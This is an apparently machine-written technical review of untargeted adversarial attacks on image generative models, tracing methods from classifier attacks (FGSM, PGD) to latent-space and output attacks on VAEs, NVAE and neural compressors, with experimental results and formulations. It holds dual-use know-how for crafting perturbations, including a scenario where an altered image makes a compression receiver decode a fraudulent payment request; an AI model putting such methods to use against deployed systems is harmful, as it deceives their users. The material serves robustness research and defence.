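# Untargeted adversarial attacks on generative models: formulation, evidence and defences

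## What is an adversarial example, and what does a generative model do with an input?

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces data, such as images, sound or text. Many generative models start from an input, such as a photograph to compress or a picture to edit. In an untargeted adversarial attack, the attacker makes a small change to this input to move the output as far as possible from what the model would normally produce, without choosing what the new output will be. Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture, and most of the vocabulary and methods for finding these changes come from that work.

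### Adversarial examples for classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model's output goes wrong. The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation. The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which reported that classifiers gave images different labels after pixel changes that people could hardly see. In one set of examples, the classifier AlexNet labels altered photographs of other things as ostriches.

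Such perturbations rarely arise by chance, so an attack has to search for them. Szegedy and colleagues ran some of their experiments on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise nearly twice that size caused no errors in the same network, and noise five times that size caused a 5% error rate.

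What it searches for depends on the goal. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, as with the ostriches. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, write the untargeted problem for a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ as a search for the nearest image with a different label:

$$\min_{x^*} \; d(x, x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x^*) \neq f(x)$$

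Here $d$ is a distance between images. In the targeted version, the condition is instead $f(x^*) = y_t$, where $y_t$ is the attacker's chosen label.

The second standard form fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the most harm that size allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of their account of robustness:

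$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The perturbation is $\delta$, the model's parameters are $\theta$, and $y$ is the correct label. Training minimises the loss $L$, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the attack budget. The inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original make up the norm ball, and the attacker searches this ball for the input with the highest loss.

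The two forms are closely related. If the smallest perturbation that changes the label has length 3, a ball of radius 3 contains an adversarial example and a ball of radius 2.9 does not. But the first form depends on whether the label changes, and a generated image has no label. The second form needs only a quantity that can increase, so it is easier to apply to generative models, with a distance between outputs replacing the loss.

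### What fits inside a norm ball

A norm measures the length of a perturbation, and two norms are the most common in the literature. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the ℓ∞ ball by how computers store images. An 8-bit image records each colour value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255, and discards differences finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to them. Most experiments allow larger changes. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, the most common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. This budget lets each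 colour value move up or down by as many as 8 levels.

On a 256×256 colour image the same budget applies to 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values. If every one of them moves by the full 8 levels, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation on a 0 to 1 scale is

$$\sqrt{196{,}608} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 13.9$$

An ℓ2 ball of radius 13.9 contains that faint, even perturbation, but it also contains very different ones. For example, turning an 8×8 patch from pure black to pure white changes 192 values by 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 length of $\sqrt{192} \approx 13.86$. The ℓ∞ ball excludes this small but glaring white square, so a budget means little unless its norm is also given.

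An ℓ2 budget also means little without the size of the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 length of only 1.74. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses ℓ2 budgets between 0.1 and 2.0 on that dataset. A budget of 0.5 can move every value by about 2.3 levels, or a single value halfway across its range.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such faint changes can matter. Suppose there are $n$ values and the weights have average magnitude $m$. An attacker who moves each value by $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. With 196,608 values and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the shift is about $6{,}170m$. If the signs are random instead, the perturbation has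 the same ℓ∞ size, but most of the changes cancel, and for weights of equal magnitude the typical shift is only about $14m$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. Researchers still dispute whether linearity is the whole explanation. Salvatore and colleagues, for instance, attribute adversarial examples to the enormous range of images that a network confidently assigns to each class.

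### One step of projected gradient ascent

The linear argument also leads to a method of attack. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each input value, the direction that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, changing each input value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it made one network trained on MNIST misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

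Projected gradient ascent replaces the single leap with many short steps. It often goes by the name PGD, for projected gradient descent, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. One step, in the ℓ∞ version that Mądry and colleagues used, is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. Their CIFAR-10 settings were a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2 levels. Take a colour value that stands at 120 in the original image, so that the ball allows anything from 112 to 128, and suppose earlier steps have brought it to 127.

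1. Compute the gradient at the current image. Suppose it is positive for this value, so that raising the value raises the loss.
2. Step in that direction by 2 levels, to 129.
3. Project. Since 129 lies outside the ball, the value goes back to 128.

All the other values go through the same operations at the same time. The attacker also keeps every value between 0 and 255, so the result is still a valid image. In an ℓ2 ball, the projection scales the perturbation as a whole. For example, if its length has reached 0.6 and the budget is 0.5, the attacker multiplies it by 5/6.

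Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, so this is a white-box attack. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or computes the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes that it transfers. The difference in accuracy can be large. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples to harden it, then attacked it with seven steps of PGD. The network classified 50.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 64.2% when they computed the perturbations on an independently trained copy. White-box attacks are the harder test, so success against black-box attacks alone is weak evidence that a defence works.

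Even a white-box search can miss the worst point, because the loss over the ball has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the searches ended at different points with very similar losses. They took this as evidence that attackers who rely on gradients would not do much better than PGD, while granting that isolated higher peaks might exist. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that a model is robust, though a successful one proves that it is vulnerable. Researchers can only estimate robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, by running strong attacks. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this estimate is an upper bound, since researchers may later find a better attack.

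By that measure, classifiers have improved, but the problem is still open. At the 8/255 budget, a standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classifies 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. The hardened network of 2017 had a robust accuracy of 45.8% against a 20-step attack. The strongest of the ten models in *Auto-ART* reaches 70.69%.

### From image to code and back

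An autoencoder outputs an image, whereas a classifier outputs a label. Its encoder compresses the input image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder uses the code to build a reconstruction of the image. In the notation of *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026), a technical history of the field, the encoder is $z = f_\phi(x)$ and the decoder is $\hat{x} = g_\theta(z)$, where the code $z$ has fewer dimensions than the image $x$. Training adjusts both networks to make the average squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ small. The decoder receives only $z$, so a faint perturbation of $x$ that moves $z$ a long way can alter the whole reconstruction.

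A plain autoencoder can rebuild images but is poor at inventing them, because a code picked at random often decodes to nonsense. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes. In the usual version this is a Gaussian. For each image the encoder computes a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every dimension of the code, and the model then draws

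$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x) \odot \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\xi$ is fresh random noise. Kingma and Welling wrote the draw this way so that gradients could pass back through it during training. The same gradients reach all the way to the input, which is exactly what a white-box attacker needs. The noise has another consequence: the same image gives a slightly different reconstruction on every run, so anyone measuring the damage from an attack has to separate it from the model's own variation.

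Training maximises an objective with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The encoder's distribution is $q(z|x)$, the decoder's is $p(x|z)$, and $p(z)$ is the prior, a fixed distribution over codes that is normally the standard Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. The first term is higher when the reconstruction is more faithful. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, it is the negative squared error, up to constants. The second term subtracts a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over draws from the first distribution, of the first's log-probability minus the second's, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Maximising the whole objective raises a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to the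 image.

For Gaussians the KL term has a simple formula, a sum over the dimensions of the code:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \big(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \log \sigma_i^2 - 1\big)$$

A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 costs nothing. Moving the mean to 2 costs 2 units, and shrinking the standard deviation to 0.1 costs about 1.8. The term therefore discourages the encoder from scattering codes far from the origin or making them very precise, and reconstruction pulls the other way, since distinct and precise codes are easier to decode. (The β-VAE, a variant that figures in later work on robustness, multiplies the KL term by an adjustable weight.)

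This training gives some protection because the decoder is trained on noisy codes and so learns to turn neighbouring codes into similar images. But neither term compares an image's reconstruction with those of the other inputs in its norm ball. A VAE can therefore score well on every training image even if its encoder maps a nearly identical input to a distant code.

Larger VAEs split the code into groups. Vahdat and Kautz (2020), in *NVAE*, built a hierarchical VAE of this kind for images of up to 256×256 pixels. The distribution of each group $z_l$ depends on the groups before it, $z_{<l}$, and the objective has a KL term for each:

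$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_1|x)\,\|\,p(z_1)\big) - \sum_{l=2}^{L} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_l|x, z_{<l})\,\|\,p(z_l|z_{<l})\big)\big]$$

Generation begins with a small, coarse grid of latent variables and moves to finer grids. The coarse grids capture relations across the whole image, such as the symmetry of a face, and the finer grids add local detail. An attacker can therefore disturb latent variables at several scales.

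Vahdat and Kautz also had to limit their encoder's sensitivity, though for training stability rather than security, because training became unstable when the encoder's output changed sharply in response to its input. They added a penalty on the largest singular value of each convolutional layer, which is the most that the layer can stretch a change passing through it. The product of such factors over a stack of layers bounds how much the whole stack can stretch a change. This bound is a Lipschitz constant, and it limits how much any perturbation can change the output, whether or not it comes from an attacker.

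### Which generative models have an input to perturb

Autoencoders are also used in larger image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps to produce an image. This takes a lot of computation on full-size images, so in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder and then ran the diffusion on its latent codes. One version of the autoencoder was trained with a slight KL penalty, like a VAE's. With a downsampling factor of 8, a 512×512 image becomes a 64×64 grid of code vectors. After the last denoising step, the decoder turns the code into pixels in one pass.

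When such a model generates a picture from a text prompt alone, it starts from noise, and no source image goes through the encoder. In editing, the user supplies a source image. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, describes current systems that use the same network for generation and editing and change only its input. Six of the ten recent technical reports it compares take this approach. The VAE is still the dominant encoder for diffusion models, and *SpeeDiff* (2026) trains a VAE with a Gaussian output from scratch together with its diffusion model. Some newer designs replace the VAE with a pretrained vision model, or work on raw pixels with no encoder. Findings about VAEs apply most directly to the systems that still contain one.

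A basic generative adversarial network turns random noise into an image, so it has no source picture for an attacker to alter. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data (2021)*, a survey of these networks and VAEs, also covers attacks on other parts, including the training data and the latent code. An attack within a norm ball around an input needs a model that accepts an input with continuous values. Such models include autoencoders, VAEs, networks that translate one image into another, diffusion models that edit or restore a given picture, and models that take an image with a question and answer in text. A text-only prompt is harder to fit into this scheme because words are discrete, so a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 8/255.

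## How were attacks first carried over from classifiers to generative models?

The first attacks on generative models date from 2016 and 2017. They grew out of the idea, from research on classifiers, that an attacker can try to change the numbers inside a network instead of its final label. In an autoencoder, those numbers include the latent code. Nearly all the early attacks were targeted, and the few untargeted ones worked poorly.

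### Imitating another image inside the network

A classifier passes an image through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the output of the one before it into a new list of numbers. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that an attacker can make these internal numbers imitate those of a different picture. They had first posted the paper in November 2015. Their attack starts from a source image $I_s$ and a guide image $I_g$, and searches for an image that stays close to the source but matches the guide inside the network:

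$$\min_{I} \; \|\varphi_k(I) - \varphi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

Here $\varphi_k(I)$ is the list of numbers at layer $k$, and $\delta$ is the attack budget. A budget of 10 levels out of 255 was usually enough and left little or no visible trace of the guide in the altered picture.

Most of the tests used CaffeNet, a classifier that takes in 154,587 values per image and has 4,096 at FC7, a layer near its output. With the 10-level budget, the attack removed an average of 88% of the distance between the source and the guide at that layer. The objective does not include labels, but for 100 random pairs of images, the network gave the altered image the guide's label 95 times and never gave it the source's label.

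These results are hard to explain by linearity alone. Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image and repeated the search. The altered images moved at most a fifth of the way to the guide, whereas attacks on the real network moved them at least halfway at the larger budgets. The attack also worked on networks with random, untrained weights, so the weakness may come partly from the architecture.

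The attack worked less well on handwritten digits and low-resolution images. Many of these required a perturbation budget large enough to leave traces of the guide image visible. Most early experiments on autoencoders used these kinds of images.

### The first attacks on autoencoders

An attacker can alter an image so that a model's internal representation of it resembles that of another image. A classifier then outputs the wrong label, while an autoencoder's decoder turns the altered representation into a picture.

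Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, began with the more obvious approach. They altered an image to bring its reconstruction as close as possible to a chosen target image, but this only blurred the reconstruction. They then aimed at the latent code:

$$\min_{d} \; \Delta(z_a, z_t) + C\|d\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L \le x + d \le U$$

The perturbation is $d$, the code of the altered image is $z_a$, and the code of the target image is $z_t$. The bounds $L$ and $U$ keep every pixel value valid. $\Delta$ measures the gap between the two codes, and the constant $C$ sets how heavily the perturbation's size is penalised. Increasing $C$ makes the distortion less visible but leaves $z_a$ further from $z_t$.

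For plain autoencoders, $\Delta$ was the Euclidean distance. For VAEs, whose codes are Gaussian distributions, they used the KL divergence, which worked better in practice. For one dimension of the code it is

$$\log\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_a} + \frac{\sigma_a^2 + (\mu_a - \mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose the means differ by 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.125 if both standard deviations are 1 but 12.5 if both are 0.1, although the Euclidean distance between the means is the same. The search therefore concentrates on the dimensions where the encoder's standard deviations are smallest.

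Tabacof and colleagues attacked 25 random pairs of images, trying 100 values of $C$ for each pair. They used MNIST and SVHN, a set of cropped photographs of house numbers. Perturbations as faint as those that fool classifiers left the reconstructions essentially unchanged, and the input had to be heavily distorted to produce a close copy of the target. Between these extremes, the trade-off between perturbation size and closeness to the target was almost linear. For some pairs, they could find a tolerable compromise by tuning $C$ by hand. VAEs were slightly more resistant than plain autoencoders, and models trained on MNIST were much more resistant than those trained on SVHN.

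The researchers had hoped for a sudden collapse, like the flip of a classifier's label. But when they examined classifiers on the same datasets, they found that much of the suddenness came from measuring the change in probabilities. If $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's label, the logit is $\log(p/(1-p))$, and the logit rose roughly in proportion to the perturbation. Logits of −10, −5, 0 and 5 are evenly spaced, but they correspond to probabilities of about 0.005%, 0.7%, 50% and 99.3%. A steadily growing perturbation therefore changes the label abruptly. An attacker who wants a generative model to produce a different picture has no such threshold to cross and must change the whole output.

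### A VAE as a compression channel

Kos and colleagues, working on the same problem at the time, described a situation in which someone might want to mount such an attack. A sender and a receiver share a VAE. To save bandwidth, the sender transmits only latent codes, which the receiver decodes into images. The attacker has a copy of the VAE but no control over the transmitted data.

The attacker adds a perturbation to a picture of a kitten and puts it on a web page. The sender sees an ordinary kitten, encodes the picture and transmits the code. The receiver's decoder then produces a picture the attacker chose, such as a request to send money to the attacker's bank account. The attack also works if someone stores compressed images and decodes them later. Kos and colleagues gave the example of a surveillance system that compresses its video before other software analyses it.

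They wrote the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{x^*} \; L(x, x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Oracle}(G(x^*)) = y_t$$

where $L$ is a distance between images, $G$ is the whole generative model, encoder and decoder together, and $y_t$ is the class of output that the attacker wants. This is the targeted problem for classifiers with one addition: an oracle, meaning some reliable judge, has to decide which class the output belongs to. In practice the judge can be a person or another classifier.

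Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), in *LatentPoison*, moved the attacker between the sender and the receiver, where it could alter the code itself. Their method learns one vector that can be added to almost any code. On CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, the vector turned unsmiling faces into smiling ones. In one version of the attack, a separate classifier recognised the false smiles with an average confidence of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for reconstructions of people who were really smiling. *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (2025) studies an attacker in the same position, in systems that transmit learned codes instead of pixels. These attacks leave the input image untouched, so a norm ball around the input does not limit them.

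### Three ways to reach the target

The oracle's verdict gives no gradient to follow, so Kos and colleagues replaced the condition with a loss and minimised a sum:

$$\min_{x^*} \; \lambda L(x, x^*) + \mathcal{L}(x^*)$$

The first term penalises the size of the perturbation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. They tried three choices for $\mathcal{L}$.

The classifier attack turns the problem back into a familiar one. The attacker freezes the generative model and trains a small classifier on its latent codes. The loss is then the ordinary classification loss for the label that the attacker wants:

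$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}} = -\log p_{\text{class}}\big(y_t \mid f_{\text{enc}}(x^*)\big)$$

Any existing attack on classifiers can minimise this objective. But the objective does not include the decoder, so the search can succeed against the added classifier without producing the right picture.

The VAE-loss attack aims at the picture directly. The attacker picks a target image $x_t$ and computes its reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$ once. The loss is the VAE's own training objective, with that reconstruction in place of the original image. As a quantity to minimise, it is

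$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x^*)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + H(\hat{x}_t, \hat{x}^*)$$

where $\hat{x}^*$ is the reconstruction of the altered image and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between the two reconstructions. Every step of the search requires a full pass through the encoder and the decoder.

The latent-space attack applies the method of Sabour and colleagues to the code:

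$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = \|z_t - f_{\text{enc}}(x^*)\|_2, \qquad z_t = f_{\text{enc}}(x_t)$$

This attack needs only the encoder. The attacker can also set $z_t$ to the average code of many images, such as thin, upright zeros, to target a style of digit without a suitable picture of it.

### Results on digits, house numbers and faces

Kos and colleagues tested plain VAEs and VAE-GANs, but for MNIST they showed only the VAE-GAN results because its images are sharper. A VAE-GAN is a VAE whose decoder trains against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish reconstructions from real images. Most of the reported reconstructions use the mean of the encoder's distribution as the code, without random noise. Most of the attacks still worked when the researchers put the noise back.

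The table gives the mean ℓ2 length of the perturbations and the time needed to make 1,000 adversarial examples.

| Attack | MNIST, ℓ2 length | MNIST, seconds | SVHN, ℓ2 length | SVHN, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |
| VAE loss | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
| Latent space | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |

On MNIST, the latent-space attack was the fastest and used the smallest perturbations, but they were still clearly visible. A perturbation of length 2.96 has a root-mean-square change of 0.105 per pixel, or about 27 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Random noise of similar size did not significantly change the reconstructions, so the direction of the perturbation mattered as well as its size.

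The classifier attack almost always fooled the added classifier, whose accuracy on the altered images fell below 2% for every target digit. However, the reconstructed images often didn't match the classifier's labels. When the target was a 4, the decoder mostly produced something like a 5, and none of the reconstructions passed as a 4. Kos and colleagues suggested that the added classifier gives confident labels to codes far from any it was trained on, and that the decoder can't turn such codes into plausible digits.

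The choice of target also mattered. When a latent-space attack aimed at one randomly chosen 8, none of the reconstructions passed as an 8, though most turned into some other digit. When the target was instead the average latent code of all the 8s in the training set, between 12% and 100% passed, depending on the original digit.

The attacks' results differed more on SVHN. In one comparison with 0 as the target, about 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent-space attack were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 from the VAE-loss attack. The latent-space attack's success also varied by target. It succeeded for 90% to 99% of images, depending on the original digit, when the target was 5, but for only 5% to 14% when the target was 8. No tested setting of the classifier attack worked on SVHN, so its short perturbations in the table don't show that it was efficient.

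Faces have no natural classes, so on CelebA they ran only the latent-space and VAE-loss attacks, on images of 64×64 pixels. This time the VAE-loss attack did better than the latent-space attack, giving better copies of the target face with a smaller perturbation (mean length 8.98, compared with 9.78). This fits poorly with their own summary that the latent-space attack consistently gave the best results. It also shows that an attack on the output can do much more than blur the reconstruction, which is all it had done for Tabacof and colleagues.

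The latent-space attack nevertheless became the usual choice. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) still described it as the best-performing attack on VAEs in the literature. In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) minimised the same kind of distance between encoder outputs to attack neural image compressors. They searched for collisions, which are pairs of images that look different but compress to exactly the same file. Ordinary gradient descent either stalled or turned the first image into the second, but the search found collisions when they let it change only every third row of pixels. A digital signature on such a file is valid for both images.

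### The untargeted trials

Kos and colleagues also tried to run the latent-space attack without a target. They reversed the goal, so that the search pushed the altered image's code as far as possible from the original's. With the penalty on perturbation size still in place, the problem becomes

$$\min_{x^*} \; \lambda\|x - x^*\|_2 - \|f_{\text{enc}}(x) - f_{\text{enc}}(x^*)\|_2$$

The attack usually failed to produce a reasonable adversarial example, because the latent distance can always grow, so the loss can fall without limit.

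Adjusting $\lambda$ doesn't solve this problem, as a simplified encoder shows. Suppose a perturbation of length $r$ moves the code by $sr$, where $s$ is a fixed stretching factor. The total loss is then $(\lambda - s)r$. If $s$ is greater than $\lambda$, increasing $r$ always lowers the loss, so the search keeps enlarging the perturbation until the image no longer resembles the original. (Limits on pixel values would stop this growth, but only at an image with extreme colours.) If $s$ is less than $\lambda$, the loss is lowest with no perturbation. No value of $\lambda$ makes the search settle on a small, nonzero perturbation. A targeted attack avoids this problem because the distance to the target's code can't fall below zero. Once the search is close to the target, a larger perturbation barely reduces that distance but still increases the penalty on its size.

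Replacing the penalty with a norm-ball constraint fixes this by capping the size of the perturbation. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) maximises the same latent distance under such a constraint.

Limiting the size of the perturbation does not guarantee a strong attack. Kos and colleagues also combined the VAE loss with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of fixed size. They inspected the reconstructions of 100 MNIST digits and found that none of the VAE's and only two of the VAE-GAN's had turned into a different digit. A single step is a weak search, and the standard for success was strict, since a reconstruction can become much worse and still be recognisable as the same digit.

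### Which autoencoders resist better?

By 2018 the two groups disagreed about whether an attacker should aim at the code or at the output, and they had tested different models with different measures of success. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, ran both attacks on several kinds of VAE, using the MNIST, SVHN and CelebA datasets. The models included a simple VAE with fully connected layers, a convolutional VAE, which processes images with small sliding filters, and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds its reconstruction over several steps. DRAW can use an attention mechanism to work on one patch of the image at a time. Tabacof and colleagues had suggested two years earlier that DRAW might resist attacks better, because it uses the error in its reconstruction so far to correct the next step.

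For each dataset, they picked 20 random pairs of original and target images and attacked each pair at 51 settings of the constant $C$. They scored resistance by plotting the remaining distance to the target against the size of the perturbation and measuring the area under the curve. The table shows scores averaged over the three datasets, on a scale where a score near 100 means that the attack made almost no progress.

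| Model | Latent-space attack | Attack on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Simple VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

DRAW with 16 steps appears far more robust than the other models against the latent-space attack, but much of this advantage disappears when the attack targets the output. Without attention, DRAW's score falls from 75 to 26, about the same as the simple VAE's. With attention, it falls from 95 to 47, which is still the best result against this attack. Across all the models, the output attack is stronger on average, with a mean score of 33 compared with 46 for the latent-space attack. The latent-space attack is slightly stronger against the simple and convolutional VAEs.

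Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues found SVHN the easiest dataset to attack. They called CelebA the hardest, although in their averages models trained on MNIST were harder to attack, scoring 47 compared with 40 for CelebA. They also saw signs that autoencoders with better reconstructions were more resistant, but did not establish what makes a model or dataset hard to attack.

None of the attacks by Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues reproduced the target well without immediately visible distortion of the input. Kos and colleagues had described similar attacks as successful. The two groups disagree partly because they defined success differently. For most of their tests, Kos and colleagues needed only a recognisable digit of the right class, whereas Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a close copy of one particular picture.

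### Why the early attacks had targets

The compression scenario partly explains the preference for targeted attacks. An attacker who wants the receiver to see a payment request, or a contract with different terms (Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues' example), gains little from a ruined image. Tabacof and colleagues considered an attack that only ruins the reconstruction, but chose to produce a different, valid image because they thought it more dramatic.

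A target also made success easier to judge. Researchers can measure a reconstruction's distance from a chosen picture, or train a classifier to check for a chosen digit. Without a target, they have to decide how much change counts as damage, because there is no agreed point at which a reconstruction is wrong. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues said only that readers could get some impression of resistance to untargeted attacks by comparing each model's reconstructions before and after a targeted attack.

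The third reason is how the researchers limited the perturbation. Sabour and colleagues had used a fixed ℓ∞ limit. Tabacof and colleagues considered doing the same but found it "too restrictive", because the reconstructions stayed too far from the target images, so they penalised the size of the perturbation instead. A penalty made sense for an attacker with a target, but it let the perturbation keep growing in the untargeted search of Kos and colleagues, which a fixed limit would have prevented. A fixed limit is also no longer too restrictive without a target, since the attacker can accept whatever damage is possible within it.

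Research on compression later also turned to untargeted attacks. Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, pointed out that earlier attacks on VAEs had mainly used very small, simple images, such as 28×28 digits. They attacked neural compression models on full-resolution images and assumed a white-box attacker because compression methods are usually published as open standards. Their main attack maximized the distortion of the decoded image while keeping the change to the input below a threshold. They put the targeted version in a supplement.

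## How is an untargeted attack on a generative model defined?

With a fixed limit on the perturbation, an untargeted attack becomes a single maximisation problem. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, wrote it in a form general enough to cover most earlier untargeted attacks on VAEs:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\|\varepsilon\|_p \le \delta} \; \Delta\big[f(x+\varepsilon),\, f(x)\big]$$

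Here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation and $\delta$ is the attack budget, the reverse of the notation that Mądry and colleagues used for classifiers. The function $f$ is the part of the model under attack, $\Delta$ measures the difference between two of its outputs, and $p$ specifies the norm. The attacker searches the ball of radius $\delta$ around the image $x$ for the point where the output of $f$ differs most from its output for $x$.

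Kuzina and colleagues call this the unsupervised setting. Their supervised setting is a targeted attack, in which the attacker has a target image $x_t$ and minimises $\Delta[f(x+\varepsilon), f(x_t)]$ over the same ball.

The untargeted formula uses only the model's normal behaviour as its reference, so an attacker can apply it to any image without a label or a correct answer. But it doesn't measure output quality, so a model that turned every input into the same grey square would count as perfectly robust.

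### The part of the model under attack

If $f$ is the encoder alone, the attack pushes the latent code away from its usual value, and if $f$ also includes the decoder, the attack changes the reconstruction. Some systems feed a VAE's codes to a classifier. For these, $f$ can be the encoder followed by the classifier, and the attack changes the label without using the decoder.

In a hierarchical VAE such as NVAE, the attacker also has to choose which groups of latent variables to include in the objective. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, reported that an effective attack on NVAE had to concentrate on the coarsest groups. In their targeted attacks on 15 CelebA faces, the attacked reconstructions scored 0.25 for similarity to the normal ones when the objective covered one group, and 0.46 when it covered eight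 (identical images score 1). Covering eight groups therefore did less damage, even though the measured distance between the codes rose from 270 to 803. Part of that rise may come from adding up more groups. Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, instead attacked all of NVAE's groups together.

The function $f$ can also include a defence. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence, is then the same maximisation problem with a different $f$. For example, Kuzina and colleagues (2022) propose a defence that adjusts the latent code before decoding. To test it against an adaptive attack, they made the adjusted code the output of $f$.

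### The distance between two outputs

For reconstructions, the usual distance is Euclidean. For codes there are more options, because a VAE's encoder outputs a distribution.

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance between the encoder's means for the original and perturbed inputs. It ignores the encoder's standard deviation, but an experiment in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* suggests that this omission matters little. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021) attacked 25 images on each of several VAEs and let the perturbation affect only the encoder's mean, only its standard deviation, or both. Most of the damage came through the mean.

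The KL divergence accounts for the standard deviations, but its value depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose one dimension of the code normally has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attack changes these to 0.5 and 0.1. The KL divergence of the attacked distribution from the normal one is about 1.9. In the opposite order it is about 59.7, mostly because the attacked distribution is so narrow. An attacker who maximises the KL divergence in this opposite order can therefore increase it a lot by shrinking the standard deviation, even if the mean hardly moves. The symmetric KL divergence is the average of the two values, about 30.8 here.

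The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and is about 1.03 in the same example. Cosine similarity, another common choice, compares only the directions of two lists of numbers, so doubling every number in a code counts as no change.

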